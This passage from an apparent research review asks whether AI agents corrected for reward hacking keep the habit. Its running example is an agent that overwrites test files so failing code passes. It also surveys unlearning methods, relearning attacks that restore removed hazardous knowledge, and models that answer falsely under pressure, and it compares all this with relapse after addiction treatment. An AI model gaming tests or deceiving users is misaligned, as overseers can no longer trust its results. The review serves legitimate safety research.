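A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a fact from the model's internal activity, such as whether the test file is writable. If the probe succeeds, the corrected agent still represents that fact. This is weak evidence that the old behaviour persists unless the probe does better on the corrected agent than on one that never cheated. An honest agent that reviews other people's code would also represent the fact, and a model can carry information it never uses. A failed probe is also weak evidence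 that the information is gone, because the agent may represent it in a form the probe can't detect.

Changing part of a model gives better evidence about causes. If the corrected agent relearns the exploit quickly, but no longer does so after a researcher replaces a few of its layers with those of an agent that never cheated, the original layers probably carried what remained of the habit. Gupta and colleagues used a similar method to show that certain attention heads stay in use after consistency training. However, replacing layers can damage a model in ways unrelated to the habit, and testing one component can miss another that also carries it.

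If a corrected model relearns an exploit, such as overwriting tests, faster than a comparison model learns it, something useful survived the correction, but the speed doesn't show what. The comparison model needs the same training history apart from the exploit, because any agent trained on years of code might learn to overwrite tests quickly. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the behaviour was erased, because strong suppression takes time to undo.

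### An artificial language with deleted rules

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured suppression and forgetting separately, using an artificial language whose rules they knew exactly. Each 16-token sentence grows from a single symbol over four levels. At each level, every symbol expands into one of its six permitted pairs of symbols, which work as synonyms. The researchers trained a small language model with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in these sentences.

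They then deleted half of the rules, which left three pairs for each symbol at every level, and continued training on sentences that used only the remaining rules. Nothing in the training penalised the deleted rules. For the date agent, the equivalent would be SFT on transcripts that contain only honest repairs.

The researchers tracked:

- how often the model's own sentences used a deleted rule
- how much the model's internal activity changed when a deleted pair replaced a permitted synonym in the text
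- how well the model predicted a permitted ending for text that contained deleted rules

At first, half of the rules in the model's sentences were deleted ones, but this share soon fell to nearly zero. The model's internal activity hardly changed, and when given text full of deleted rules, it still predicted the endings almost as well as possible. It stopped treating the deleted pairs as synonyms only after orders of magnitude more training, in runs of up to 10 million steps. Its predictions from such text got worse at about the same time.

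The time to suppression was proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of pairs kept per symbol and ℓ is the level of the rule. With three pairs kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom. A higher-level rule affects the next token less directly, so each example gives a weaker signal about it. Luo and colleagues derived the formula from the first training step of a simplified model. They concede that the derivation strictly holds only for the bottom level, but their measurements fit the formula at all four levels.

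### Why forgetting takes so much longer

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by two kinds of movement in the weights. They trained with Adam, a common method that rescales updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. While the model still produces deleted rules, the data push consistently against them. The relevant weights keep moving in the same direction, so after t steps they have moved about ηt. Once the outputs match the data, mostly noise remains, because each batch contains different sentences. Random steps partly cancel out, so after t steps a weight has typically moved only about η√t. This gives:

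steps to move a distance d under a steady push = d/η

steps to move a distance d under noise = (d/η)²

Suppose one weight must move by 0.01 to suppress a behaviour, and another must move by 0.01 to damage the representation behind it. At a learning rate of 0.0001, suppression takes 100 steps and the damage takes 10,000. At 0.00001, suppression takes 1,000 steps and the damage takes a million. Correction at a lower learning rate therefore spends far more steps with clean outputs and an intact representation.

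The researchers checked this at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate made the suppression curves line up, and multiplying it by the square of the learning rate made the forgetting curves line up. They also changed the training so that it stopped pushing against tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed just as before, so continued suppression of the behaviour was not what eventually erased them.

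Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed the forgetting and, when the pull was strong enough, prevented it for the whole run, without slowing the suppression. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights towards zero, sped up the forgetting when it was strong enough. Two corrections could therefore suppress the behaviour equally well in the outputs but leave very different amounts of it in the model.

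### Stopping when the outputs look clean

A developer who ends a correction as soon as the exploit rate reaches zero will probably stop before much forgetting has happened. To see what difference this makes, Luo and colleagues took models from various points in the restricted training, retrained them on the full language, and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of the model's choices. Models that no longer used the deleted rules but still had intact representations of them relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained model learned them. Models that had also lost the representations were faster only at the top level. These measurements come from a single run.

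At the bottom level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, even while probes showed that the representations were intact. An untrained model learns these rules within very few steps, but a corrected one must first undo the suppression. So although He and colleagues found that corrected models became misaligned more slowly than an untouched one, this doesn't show that their corrections had erased the fault.

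It's not clear that training for longer would help. The forgetting in these experiments came from untargeted drift, which could also weaken any skill that the correction data don't exercise. The date agent might lose its ability to write Java before it lost the exploit. If the developer protected that ability by pulling the weights towards their earlier values, this might protect the exploit too.

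Luo and colleagues also tested natural language, training a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French, then on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French well before step 100 of the English-only training, but its representations of French sentences broke down only after about that point. When the researchers reintroduced French after 100 steps, the model recovered it almost immediately. After 1,000 steps, it needed nearly as much training to recover French as a model that had only learned English needed to learn it. The result was similar for English and Turkish, which are less alike than English and French.

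The delay was much shorter here than in the artificial language, so it may vary a lot between models and tasks. In the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, which were trained to drop certain code-formatting styles, the separation appeared only in some cases. All of these experiments used SFT, and none involved an exploit.

### A forgotten language

Some people adopted abroad in early childhood can't speak or understand their first language, but relearn its sounds faster than people who never heard it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues reproduced this in speech-recognition models by training them on one language and then switching abruptly to another (*Lost but not erased*, 2026).

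After a model trained on German was switched to French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell within 4,000 updates to 25.9%, about what the system achieved with shuffled audio (25.4%). Its accuracy in French eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

Probes could still identify German speech sounds better in the German-first model than in the French-only one, mainly in its earliest layers. The researchers also compared how different models organised the same German recordings internally. On a scale from 0% for models of different languages to 100% for models of the same language, the German-first model scored 8.3% for resemblance to German models. A model that had started with English scored 6.3%, and the error ranges overlapped. English and German are related, so this comparison couldn't show whether the resemblance came from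 German itself.

The evidence from relearning was clearer. The German-first model reached 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the English-first model. These figures imply that starting with English saved less than 2% of the steps, so most of the advantage came from German. Swapping early layers between the German-first and French-only models shrank the gap between them more than swapping later layers did. The German-first model seems to have kept low-level processing of sound, but little trace of German in its later layers.

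The exploit experiments lack a control like the English-first model. For the date agent, the control would be an agent that learned a different exploit, was corrected, and was then trained on overwriting tests. Without this control, a developer might mistake a general readiness to learn exploits for the survival of a particular one.

Longer early training didn't always leave a stronger trace. In three of four language pairs, the trace peaked after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and then slowly declined. An agent that has practised an exploit for longer may therefore not always retain more of it.

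### How unlearning methods work

The models above forgot as a side effect of other training, whereas unlearning methods are designed to make a model forget something specific. They typically use a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

Gradient ascent, which researchers were applying to language models by 2023, runs ordinary training backwards. It changes the weights to make the forget set less likely. Because a probability can always get closer to zero, the push never has to stop, and it can wreck the rest of the model. A common version therefore combines it with normal training on the retain set:

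loss = retain loss − forget loss

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), introduced in 2024, weakens its push against a text as that text becomes less likely than it was at the start. With β set to 1, the push falls to about 2% of its initial strength once the text is 100 times less likely. Both methods train the model not to write certain text without training it to write anything else instead, which is risky. In He and colleagues' unlearning tests, one model lost almost all of its correct answers on cued questions along with the exploit.

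Other methods act on internal activity. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, minimises:

‖h − c·u‖²

Here h is the activity in a chosen layer as the model reads the forget set, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push h in that direction. A second term keeps the layer's activity on the retain set close to what it was. When a forbidden topic comes up, the later layers receive something like noise.

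### Relearning as a test

If unlearning has worked, a little further training shouldn't bring the removed material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases in which it did. In one, researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, but the model reproduced the passage after training on general descriptions of the characters. In the other, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that training on subjects such as chemistry restored a model's unlearned knowledge of business.

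Deeb and Roger also devised a stricter test, in which they make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. They choose facts that reveal as little as possible about one another, so most of the knowledge that returns must have survived the unlearning. In their tests, the model recovered more than 88% of its knowledge, according to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had removed.

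Unrelated data can restore forgotten material partly because the two may share a form. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget 10 invented authors, then retrained it on either other facts about those authors or questions about different authors' names, written in the same sentence pattern as the forgotten questions. The questions with the matching pattern restored the forgotten names more strongly. When the model had been made to forget through 50 steps of gradient ascent, these questions brought names back within a few updates, while the facts about the same authors restored nothing.

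Yoon and colleagues dispute an earlier benchmark's finding that topic matters most. They argue that the result arose because the benchmark's larger data sets got more training steps. With equal steps, most of the difference disappeared, and on the Harry Potter material, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books. Rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning made the forgetting last better. A developer who corrects the date agent should therefore vary the form of the transcripts and run relearning tests on unrelated tasks in the original format.

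### Better unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, explain why ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse. A model can become less likely to write "The capital of France is Paris" by forgetting what a capital is. In their test, unlearning that sentence also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Later training on almost any text about capitals would then repair the concept and make the model more likely to write the Paris sentence again.

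CIR finds the patterns of internal activity that many texts share and removes them before computing each update, so that the update mostly affects what is specific to the fact being unlearned. The unlearning also uses a loss that disrupts the model's MLP blocks, which store much of its factual knowledge. In the experiments, unlearning resisted reversal only while the loss on ordinary text had risen by less than 0.1%.

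Xiao and colleagues measured the same weakness along separate directions of internal activity. Unlearning mostly changed a few dominant directions, where activity varies most across texts, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Their approximate formula for the share reversed is:

share reversed = 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

A given amount of retraining reverses less of the change along directions with lower variance. If it reverses 90% of the change along one direction, the same retraining reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant, high-variance directions from the loss calculation.

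The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, using the 80/20 test. Guessing would score about 25%. The last column gives its MMLU score after unlearning, as a check on general knowledge.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP disruption | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
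| MLP disruption + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP disruption + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Retraining recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy after RMU, but only about 18% after the best combination, which barely reduced general knowledge. This is a large improvement, but the result covers only one way of attacking the model, and multiple-choice scores can mislead. Sondej and Yang found that one loss function stopped a model from recalling an answer but not from recognising it in a list. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise found that models with the same multiple-choice score could differ greatly when they answered in their own words.

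Two papers from late 2026 report similar progress. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) added a step called update-matched unlearning to several existing methods, and less of the forgotten material came back after harmful or harmless retraining. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned a tenth of a data set and were then retrained on a tenth of the unlearned data. Those that used a version of NPO that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, rather than entry by entry, stayed close to a model never trained on the data.

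### Moving the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show most directly that a model can retain an ability that no longer appears in its outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they then trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

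They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two students had learned the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. Arithmetic experiments, which aimed to make models forget multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

A developer rarely has a clean model to copy, so the researchers used standard methods to make a model unlearn Korean, then trained a fresh model to imitate it. This second step, called distillation, made relearning much slower. In some cases the new model was nearly as slow as one trained without the unwanted data.

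Distilling into a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They shrank the unlearned model's weights, added random noise, and trained the damaged model to recover the unlearned model's outputs:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

When α is 0, nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1, the model starts from scratch. More damage made the forgetting last better but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute. Results were weaker on Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose general-knowledge score fell by about 5%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers think this was because they distilled the model on too little data.

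Distillation is appealing for the date agent because a fresh model can learn only what the teacher's outputs convey. But those outputs would have to be almost free of cheating, since in *Countdown-Code* a few cheats among the SFT examples led to widespread cheating once RL began.

### Facts and tendencies

Most unlearning research tries to remove facts, whereas an exploit is a tendency to act in a certain way, so the same method may not work for both. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that an objective designed for dangerous knowledge cut toxic language by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity, which acted on several layers at once, cut it by 6–24%. They also cite a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and others, in which DPO made a model less toxic by routing activity around the components that promote toxicity, leaving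 those components largely unchanged.

CIR treats patterns shared by many texts as irrelevant to the target. That is reasonable when the target is an obscure fact, but Sondej and Yang warn that tendencies such as deceptiveness may depend on those common patterns. The date agent's exploit uses ordinary skills, such as finding and editing files, so a method that spares everything common might miss it.

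Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove models' tendency to deceive while keeping the related knowledge. They collected questions that two 32-billion-parameter models answered correctly in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure, such as an instruction to please a user who held a mistaken belief. They aimed to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer. Correcting the date agent similarly requires removing the link between a writable test file and the decision to overwrite it.

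PACT trains the model on its own honest answers. Each example opens with brief reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and rules out changing the answer because of it. The deception rate on new questions fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%. But ten steps of training on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception, so the removal was shallow.

Those ten steps restored deception far more easily than they created it on questions where the original model had stayed honest. This looks like savings, but the model may have stayed honest on those questions because it was surer of the answers, which would also make it harder to corrupt on them. A model that had never been deceptive under pressure would be a better control.

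The 80/20 test is also harder to interpret for tendencies than for facts. If a model relearns some facts and others return, the others must have survived. But a model that cheats on other tasks after relearning to cheat on some may simply have learned to cheat in general, as GPT-OSS did in EleutherAI's experiment. As with facts, a model can retain a tendency that its outputs don't show. The recovery percentages for facts don't carry over to tendencies, though, and we can't assume the best methods do until somebody tests them on an exploit.

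### Does a retained capacity matter?

A developer could reasonably argue that correction only needs to remove the inclination to cheat, since any good programmer knows how to overwrite a test file. Models with about the same ability to cheat can differ in their inclination to do so, as EleutherAI found when comparing two models.

Luo and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language also supports this view. After the fast suppression, they gave the model the first half of a sentence, often containing deleted rules, and let it write the rest. It almost always continued with permitted rules, so reminders of the old behaviour didn't bring it back. Once its representations of the deleted rules decayed, the model could no longer interpret the first half and often wrote endings that broke the rules of the language altogether. Its retained knowledge of the deleted rules had been helping it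 continue correctly.

Tang and Khanna found a similar drawback in real models. One alternative to PACT trained a model to give the same answers and reasoning under pressure as it gave without pressure, much like the consistency training that Gupta and colleagues tested. This removed almost all of the deception, but the model began to ignore the system prompt. It stopped following harmless instructions and keeping secrets, and it no longer mentioned the pressure in its reasoning, where a monitor might look for it. On a combined score for forgetting and retaining, PACT reached 0.94 on one model and 0.86 on the other, while no other method exceeded 0.77 on the first or 0.60 on the second.

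This shows that making a model unable to recognise a temptation can also remove useful abilities. For example, a date agent that could no longer recognise a tampered test file couldn't warn anyone about the loophole. The same evidence doesn't prove that a model must recognise a temptation to resist it, because the models that ignored the pressure were honest too.

The weakness in the argument is that a model that keeps the capacity can regain the inclination with little training. Tang and Khanna reduced this risk by simulating 16 steps of hostile training during the correction. The corrected model then withstood the ten-step attack, but it made less use of its context, and each training step took ten times as much computing. Whether the protection justifies these drawbacks depends largely on who will train the model next. A company that controls all later training can test for the exploit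 after every round, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the ten-step attack.

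## Which addiction treatments last, and how far does the comparison with AI training hold?

A company that publishes a corrected model's weights loses control of the model, much as a clinic loses control of a patient's treatment after discharge. For decades, addiction researchers have followed discharged patients to see who relapses in the weeks or months after treatment. The treatments have included extinguishing patients' responses to drug cues, paying patients to stay off drugs and blocking the drugs' effects. Some of these resemble ways of correcting a model, but a drug habit and a learned exploit also differ in ways that limit what developers can learn from these treatments.

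### Facing the cue without the drug

Cue exposure therapy uses extinction to treat addiction in people. A smoker might hold a lit cigarette without inhaling, or a drinker might smell a favourite beer without drinking it, until the craving fades.

Conklin and Tiffany (2002), in *Applying extinction research and theory to cue-exposure addiction treatments*, found 18 studies of cue-exposure therapy, nine of which had a comparison group and usable follow-up results. The average effect was d = 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.28), where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. This means about 53% of treated patients would do better than the average patient in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the therapy had no effect.

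The results behind this average differed by drug. All four alcohol trials favoured cue exposure, with effects from about 0.2 to 0.7, while all four smoking trials favoured the comparison group. Many of the smokers kept smoking during treatment, so nicotine still followed the cues that the therapy was meant to extinguish. That could explain the difference, but nine small trials aren't enough evidence to tell.

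The advantage of cue exposure for alcohol shrank as researchers completed more trials. *Cue exposure therapy for the treatment of alcohol use disorders* (Mellentin, Skøt and colleagues, 2017) covered seven trials with 447 people. In the five that counted drinking days at six months, the effect was −0.21 (−0.48 to 0.06), where a negative number means less drinking after cue exposure. Two trials that also taught people how to cope with an urge while they were feeling it had a larger effect on drinks per day, −0.50 (−0.87 to −0.12). But those two compared cue exposure with weaker alternatives, such as relaxation, and all seven trials had a high risk of bias.

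*The efficacy of conventional and technology assisted cue exposure therapy* (Thaysen-Petersen, Hammerum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 controlled trials, which were too different to combine into one average. Cue exposure reduced craving more than the comparison treatment did in 11 of the 27 trials that compared craving, and reduced consumption more in 13 of the 23 that compared consumption. Versions that used technology, often virtual reality, reduced consumption more than the comparison in 80% of trials, against 38% for conventional versions. Virtual reality can reproduce a bar or a party, so there may be less renewal when patients go back to such places.

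Those counts don't show how large the benefits were. Thaysen-Petersen and colleagues rated only two of the 44 as having a low risk of bias, and neither favoured cue exposure. In one, craving fell more in patients who looked at pictures of a cleaning agent than in those who looked at pictures of their preferred drinks. The other, *A Mobile Phone App Featuring Cue Exposure Therapy As Aftercare* (2019), assigned 164 people to cue exposure in group sessions, cue exposure through an app, or ordinary aftercare. Drinking and craving followed the same course in all three groups, up to six months after the aftercare ended.

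Exposure therapy does work for phobias and post-traumatic stress (Martin et al., 2010), so extinction can clearly help people. Conklin and Tiffany suggest that addiction might be harder to treat this way because drug use is an action that earns a reward as well as a reaction to a cue. A drinker who sits in front of a full glass may crave it less, but never learns what it is like to drink and get nothing from it. Conklin and Tiffany compare this to taking away a rat's lever and extinguishing its reaction to the light and smell of the box, after which the rat still presses the lever when it is returned.

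Locking the date agent's test file during a correction has the same weakness. The agent can't overwrite the file, so it gets no direct training not to, and it may start again when it next finds a writable test file.

### Paying people to stay off drugs

In contingency management, patients earn vouchers or prizes for meeting a goal, usually a drug-free urine sample. This adds a reward for abstinence but doesn't make the drug less rewarding.

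Contingency management works well while the payments last. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis, found an effect of d = 0.70 (0.49 to 0.92) on abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine, and 0.58 on abstinence from illicit opioids. An effect of 0.70 means about 76% of treated patients did better than the average patient in the comparison group.

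Reviews differ on how much of the effect lasts after the payments stop. *Contingency management for treatment of substance use disorders* (2006) combined 47 comparisons and found an average effect size of 0.42, but the effect declined after treatment. *Follow-up treatment effects of contingency management and motivational interviewing on substance use* (2017) found a significant effect at three months but not at any later follow-up.

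Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021) were more positive in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*. Counting only abstinence confirmed by objective tests, they concluded that the benefit lasts for up to a year. According to a summary by the Center for Health Care Strategies, patients in their 23 randomised trials who had received payments were 22% more likely to be abstinent at a median of 24 weeks after treatment. If 30 out of 100 people in a comparison group were abstinent, at most 37 out of 100 would be after contingency management. By a standard conversion, the effect of 0.70 during payment corresponds to about 3.6 times the odds of abstinence, so the lasting benefit looks much smaller.

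Paying patients for longer might help, but the evidence is unclear. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which 12 weeks of payments improved cocaine abstinence over an 18-month follow-up, especially when patients also had cognitive behavioural therapy. In another trial, 36 weeks of payments produced more cocaine-free samples in weeks 24 to 36 than 12 weeks of payments did, but the clinic was still paying the 36-week group then, so this doesn't show that the abstinence would last once the payments stopped.

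When payments end, abstaining is no longer rewarded. An old behaviour can return when its replacement stops being rewarded, which psychologists call resurgence. In *Minding the Gap*, Vinci, Sawyer and Yang (2021) list resurgence among the threats to addiction treatment and note that no study of cue exposure has tested for it.

A corrected agent could face the same problem in later training. If the date agent's new tasks are so hard that honest repairs almost never pass, overwriting the tests becomes the only reliable way to get reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, models that solved too few problems honestly went back to rewriting the tests, but these models had not been corrected beforehand.

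### Drinking with the reward blocked

Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors in the brain, which dulls the pleasure of alcohol. Someone who drinks while taking it repeats the old behaviour but gets less reward for it. This resembles extinction training in rats more closely than cue exposure does.

*Medications and Alcohol Craving* describes two experiments in which researchers watched people drink in a public bar. In the first, drinkers who were not dependent on alcohol took naltrexone for eight days before one session and a placebo before another. On naltrexone, they waited longer between their first and second drinks and drank less overall, but reported equally strong urges. In the second, 51 heavy beer drinkers also drank more slowly after a week on naltrexone.

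Larger trials have tested naltrexone. *Alcohol Use Disorder* reports a meta-analysis of 53 trials with 9,140 patients, in which daily tablets reduced the chance of a return to heavy drinking and, to a lesser extent, to any drinking. According to *Pharmacoprophylaxis of alcohol dependence*, six trials that followed patients for 14 to 40 weeks after treatment suggest that the benefit begins to fade once patients stop taking the drug.

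If blocked drinks extinguish the habit, the benefit ought to last longer than that. Perhaps little extinction took place, because patients trying to abstain rarely drink while the reward is blocked. Consistent with this, an earlier meta-analysis found that naltrexone reduced heavy drinking more when patients were not aiming for complete abstinence. But such patients probably had more heavy drinking left to reduce. The same analysis found a better response in patients who had abstained for four days before starting, which extinction doesn't obviously explain.

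Another explanation, from Conklin and Tiffany, is that the benefit fades because of renewal. Animals can tell naltrexone from salt water by how it makes them feel, so the drug may itself act as a setting. A patient might learn that alcohol is disappointing on naltrexone, then stop the tablets and return to the internal state in which alcohol was always rewarding.

In a trial by Heinälä and colleagues, patients took naltrexone daily and then, for 20 weeks, only when they craved alcohol or expected to drink. This helped prevent relapse. However, the patients could still take the drug whenever they needed it, so the trial supports continued treatment but doesn't show lasting extinction.

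For the date agent, the equivalent is to leave the test file writable and give overwriting a reward of zero. If every corrected run also has a telltale feature, such as a new line in the prompt, the agent could learn that overwriting goes unrewarded only when that line is present. A developer can delete the line from half of the runs to guard against this, but a doctor cannot easily hide the feeling of being on naltrexone.

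### Soldiers who left heroin behind

In 1971, the sociologist Lee Robins surveyed US soldiers in Vietnam and veterans who had come home. According to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*, 45% of the veterans had used opium or heroin in Vietnam, and many people worried that they would continue. But according to *Military veterans with mental health problems*, only small numbers of those who had used drugs in Vietnam continued after discharge.

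Patients treated for opioid addiction usually do worse. *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment* (2026) covers six studies of mainly opioid- or heroin-dependent patients. In these studies, between 18% and 50% of patients were abstinent 6 to 12 months after residential treatment.

One explanation is the change of setting. The soldiers had used heroin in a war zone, then moved thousands of miles from the places and people they associated with it. Patients who leave a clinic often return to the neighbourhood where they used drugs. In the terms of the rat experiments, they go from A to B and back to A. Hardly any of the soldiers went back to Vietnam, so their recovery doesn't show whether the habit would have returned there.

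The soldiers may also have differed from the patients to begin with. Veterans who continued to use opiates tended to have used drugs and broken social rules before they enlisted. The war may have led many men to use heroin who would never have tried it at home and would have stopped without help. The soldiers who "used" heroin also include men who tried it once or twice, most of whom had no addiction to recover from. No experiment compared these explanations, and several could be partly right.

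A developer should be just as careful when an agent stops cheating after moving to a different job. Hiding the payoff display made Che and Wu's agents behave safely, but only until the display came back.

### Attempts to make extinction last

Conklin and Tiffany argued that clinics were ignoring much of what animal researchers had learned about preventing relapse. They recommended extinguishing responses in several settings, giving patients a reminder of the treatment, and spacing out the sessions.

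Rats that go through extinction in several boxes show less renewal when they return to the original one. In one experiment, this happened only when there were more extinction boxes than training boxes, a condition that would be hard to meet for a smoker who has smoked almost everywhere. Only two of the 18 studies in the 2002 review took patients to places where they had used drugs. Mellentin and colleagues cite later studies that extinguished drinkers' cravings in several settings, but those studies found no renewal of craving at all, so they can't show that extra settings reduce it.

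Researchers have also tried to reduce the difference between the clinic and the patient's everyday life. Participants have brought in photographs of their own surroundings, watched videos of smoking cues at home, and carried an object they had seen only during extinction. Vinci and colleagues conclude that none of these methods completely prevented renewal. In rats, reminders of extinction also failed to prevent relearning once alcohol was available again.

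The argument for spacing sessions is that, if they are far enough apart, the response partly returns between them (spontaneous recovery) and the therapist can extinguish it again. Corty and Coon, in *The extinction of naturally occurring conditioned reactions in psychoactive substance users*, tested spacing on salivation at the sight of a lemon, a harmless stand-in for craving. Closely packed trials produced more extinction than spaced ones. Spacing could still work better in the long run, because the schedule that reduces a response fastest may not be the one that keeps it away longest.

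A more ambitious idea is to remind someone of the drug and begin extinction soon after, while the old memory may be open to change. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe rodents that drank beer or non-alcoholic beer before extinction and later showed weaker renewal. With nicotine, the method worked only if extinction came within a narrow window after the reminder. But experiments have given conflicting results on whether the reminder has to come before extinction, and some attempts to repeat the effect with learned fear have failed in both rats and people.

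In one group of alcohol and heroin patients, structured aftercare raised the median time before relapse from 75 to 209 days. This large gain came from prolonged support, so it doesn't mean that the original treatment's effects had become permanent.

The evidence that varied settings help is stronger for models than for patients. When Gupta and colleagues trained with cues throughout the prompt, their correction worked in more positions, although in one model it became weaker in the original position.

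### The comparison, item by item

| In animals or people | Nearest equivalent in a model | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal: the response returns in another setting | The exploit returns on prompts unlike those used in the correction | Well |
| Reacquisition: the response is rewarded again and returns quickly | The model relearns the exploit from a few bad examples | Well as a test, but results vary |
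| Reinstatement: contact with the reward revives the response | A displayed payoff or another agent's successful cheat sets off the exploit | Loosely |
| Resurgence: the old response returns when its replacement stops paying | The exploit returns when honest work stops earning reward | Plausibly, with little direct evidence |
| Spontaneous recovery: the response returns after a delay | None while the weights stay the same | Not at all |
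| Craving that grows during abstinence | None | Not at all |
| Practising how to cope during an urge | Practising how to turn back from a half-finished cheat | Similar procedure, different mechanism |

Renewal is the closest match between addiction and AI training. Gupta and colleagues' corrections usually weakened when the misleading cue moved to the end of the prompt. Models may be most at risk when conditions resemble the original training, since reminders of code brought back misbehaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' corrected models.

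Experiments on relearning in models have had conflicting results. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model quickly relearned the Korean it had stopped using, whereas He and colleagues' corrected models became misaligned more slowly than an untouched one, perhaps because of their extra safety training. Developers can use the relearning test from animal research, but they can't assume it will give the same result in models.

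Reinstatement is harder to translate to AI models because it involves giving a rat a free dose of the drug, and a model has no equivalent. Reward changes a model's weights during training, but a score shown to it afterwards is only information. Vaid's agents cheated more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, but they may only have learned that the cheat worked and that nobody objected.

Spontaneous recovery has no obvious equivalent in AI training. If the date agent's weights and prompt stay the same, the probabilities of its answers will be the same in a year as they are today. Its behaviour could still change if the prompt contains the date, if somebody updates its tools, or if it reads notes from earlier jobs, but these are changes of setting and so count as renewal. Further training can also bring an exploit back, as maths and code examples did to a small extent in GPT-OSS-20B, but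 the cause is then the training rather than the passage of time.

The last row concerns PEARL, He and colleagues' method of starting a model partway through a cheat and rewarding it for turning back. Therapists do something similar when they teach drinkers to cope while an urge is present. Both methods have encouraging early results, but PEARL adjusts a model's weights, while the therapy relies on a person choosing to use a skill, so success in one is only weak evidence for the other.

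### Extinction inside a prompt

Models can also learn without any change to their weights, by picking up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt and applying it to the next case. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, studied whether this kind of learning can be extinguished and whether it then returns.

Qiao mainly studied linear attention, a type of attention that keeps a running table of which cues go with which outcomes. In a version called DeltaNet, each new item changes the table S by:

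change in S = β × kᵀ(v − kS)

In this rule, k is a vector of numbers that represents the cue, v represents the outcome, kS is what the table currently predicts, and β sets the speed of learning. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the prediction error in brackets. Suppose that β is 0.5, k has length 1 and the table predicts the outcome perfectly. Each time the cue appears without the outcome, the prediction halves, so after five such items only about 3% of it remains. Later items with unrelated cues don't change that 3%. Qiao proved that the response can't recover in a single table of this kind if the later cues are unrelated to the original one.

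Real networks stack several layers, and their cues overlap, so the proof doesn't cover them. Qiao therefore trained 60 small models in 20 settings. In one-layer DeltaNet models, showing the cue without the outcome removed 96% of the learned response. Qiao then showed the models other items during a delay and tested the cue again. The largest average rise in the response in any setting was 0.29% of the original response.

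Two-layer DeltaNet models at first seemed to regain about 8% of the response, but this recovery almost vanished once Qiao controlled for two problems with the tests. The models lean towards any outcome they have seen in the prompt, even for a cue that never appeared, and some of the tests came later in the text than anything in training. Relearning under DeltaNet's rule was also no faster than the original learning, because extinction had erased the association.

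These models had at most two layers and learned artificial tasks. Softmax attention, the standard type in language models, doesn't match any of the animal-learning rules exactly. Most importantly for exploits, the experiments cover only what a model learns within a prompt, not what happens to a habit that RL has trained into the weights. But they do show that a learner can extinguish a response without keeping a hidden copy of it, so relapse in animals doesn't prove that every learning system must relapse.

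### What engineers can do that doctors can't

A developer can make a thousand identical copies of the corrected date agent and test each in a different setting, so no test affects the next. Khoo and colleagues had to use different rats for each kind of renewal test, and the differences between those rats added noise to the results. The developer can also build a second agent with the same history except for the exploit and compare the two, which addiction research can never do.

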